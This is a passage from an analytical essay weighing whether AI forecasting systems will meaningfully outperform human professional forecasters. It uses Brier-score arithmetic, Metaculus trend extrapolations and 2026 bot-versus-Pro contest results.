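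0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54

An average of 54% can therefore mean that the AI disagrees with the market by 14 percentage points on every question. By the same calculation, 56% corresponds to groups of about 67% and 33%, and 62% to groups of about 75% and 25%. The market's Brier score on these events would be 0.25, and the AI's would be 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19, respectively. Even the smallest gain is about as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025. Alexander is right to find such gains exciting, if they are possible.

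### The trend of 0.9 points a month

Alexander also argues that AI forecasters are still improving steadily. In July he estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the best AI system scored about 31 and the Pros 36. If AI keeps improving by 0.9 points a month, the rate Metaculus estimates, it would catch up in about six months and be well ahead a year later.

If the line continued, AI would reach 56 in late 2028, 65 in the second half of 2029 and 85 in mid-2031. It would reach a perfect 100 in late 2032, which is impossible if the questions involve any chance. The trend therefore has to flatten, but the line doesn't show whether that will happen at 40 or at 80.

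So far, straight-line extrapolations have predicted AI's approach to human-level forecasting fairly well, including on ForecastBench. But this doesn't help much in choosing between the two sides, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also consistent with AI matching people.

Metaculus's trend line could also hide a plateau for a while, because it is fitted only to models that advanced the frontier when they were released. If new models stopped setting records, they would add no points to the fit, and the line would keep its old slope until someone noticed how long it had been since the last record.

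Human forecasters can also improve by using AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If the Pros rely more on AI each year, they may stay level with the bots while both improve, so a tie would be poor evidence that either had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. It would also be unclear whether such Pros still count as people with "simple automated tools".

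The 2026 contests provide a first but weak test of whether the trend is continuing or has reached a plateau. Between spring and summer, the bot team gained about 1 point on the Pros, and the p-value Wilson reported implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. That result is consistent with both a continued trend, which would have produced a gain of 3.6 points over those roughly four months, and a plateau, which would have produced none.

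The Vaticinus preprint found something more like a plateau in how much accuracy language models add to market prices. But its evidence comes mainly from models with simple prompts, not from the specialised systems that are closest to the Pros.

### Results that would favour each side

Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year of his July post and decisive after two. The contest between bots and Pros should be able to provide an answer in that time. If the bots gain 0.9 points a month on the Pros, they will lead by about 10 points in summer 2027. With as much random variation as in summer 2026, that lead would be more than three standard errors from zero, so a single season could be enough to detect it.

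A lead of that size on geopolitical questions would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They don't define "meaningfully", but in the earlier example, the forecaster who could separate the 95% events from the 65% events would lead the person who always said 80% by only about 8 points. The lead would also have to remain after correcting the Pros' calibration, since Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for that weakness. A lead that came mainly from numeric or financial questions would be less relevant to their prediction.

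If the gap stayed within two or three points of zero for several seasons, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if the underlying models were still improving quickly at other tasks. But chance wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because AI forecasters read mostly the same published sources as people and may lack the private information or training data needed to do better.

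Metaculus could investigate this now by averaging the Pro team's and the bot team's forecasts on questions that have already resolved. If both teams are close to the true probabilities, their forecasts should nearly agree, and the average should score about the same as either team. If the average clearly beats both on a large set of questions, the teams are making different mistakes, and at least some of their remaining error is not due to chance.
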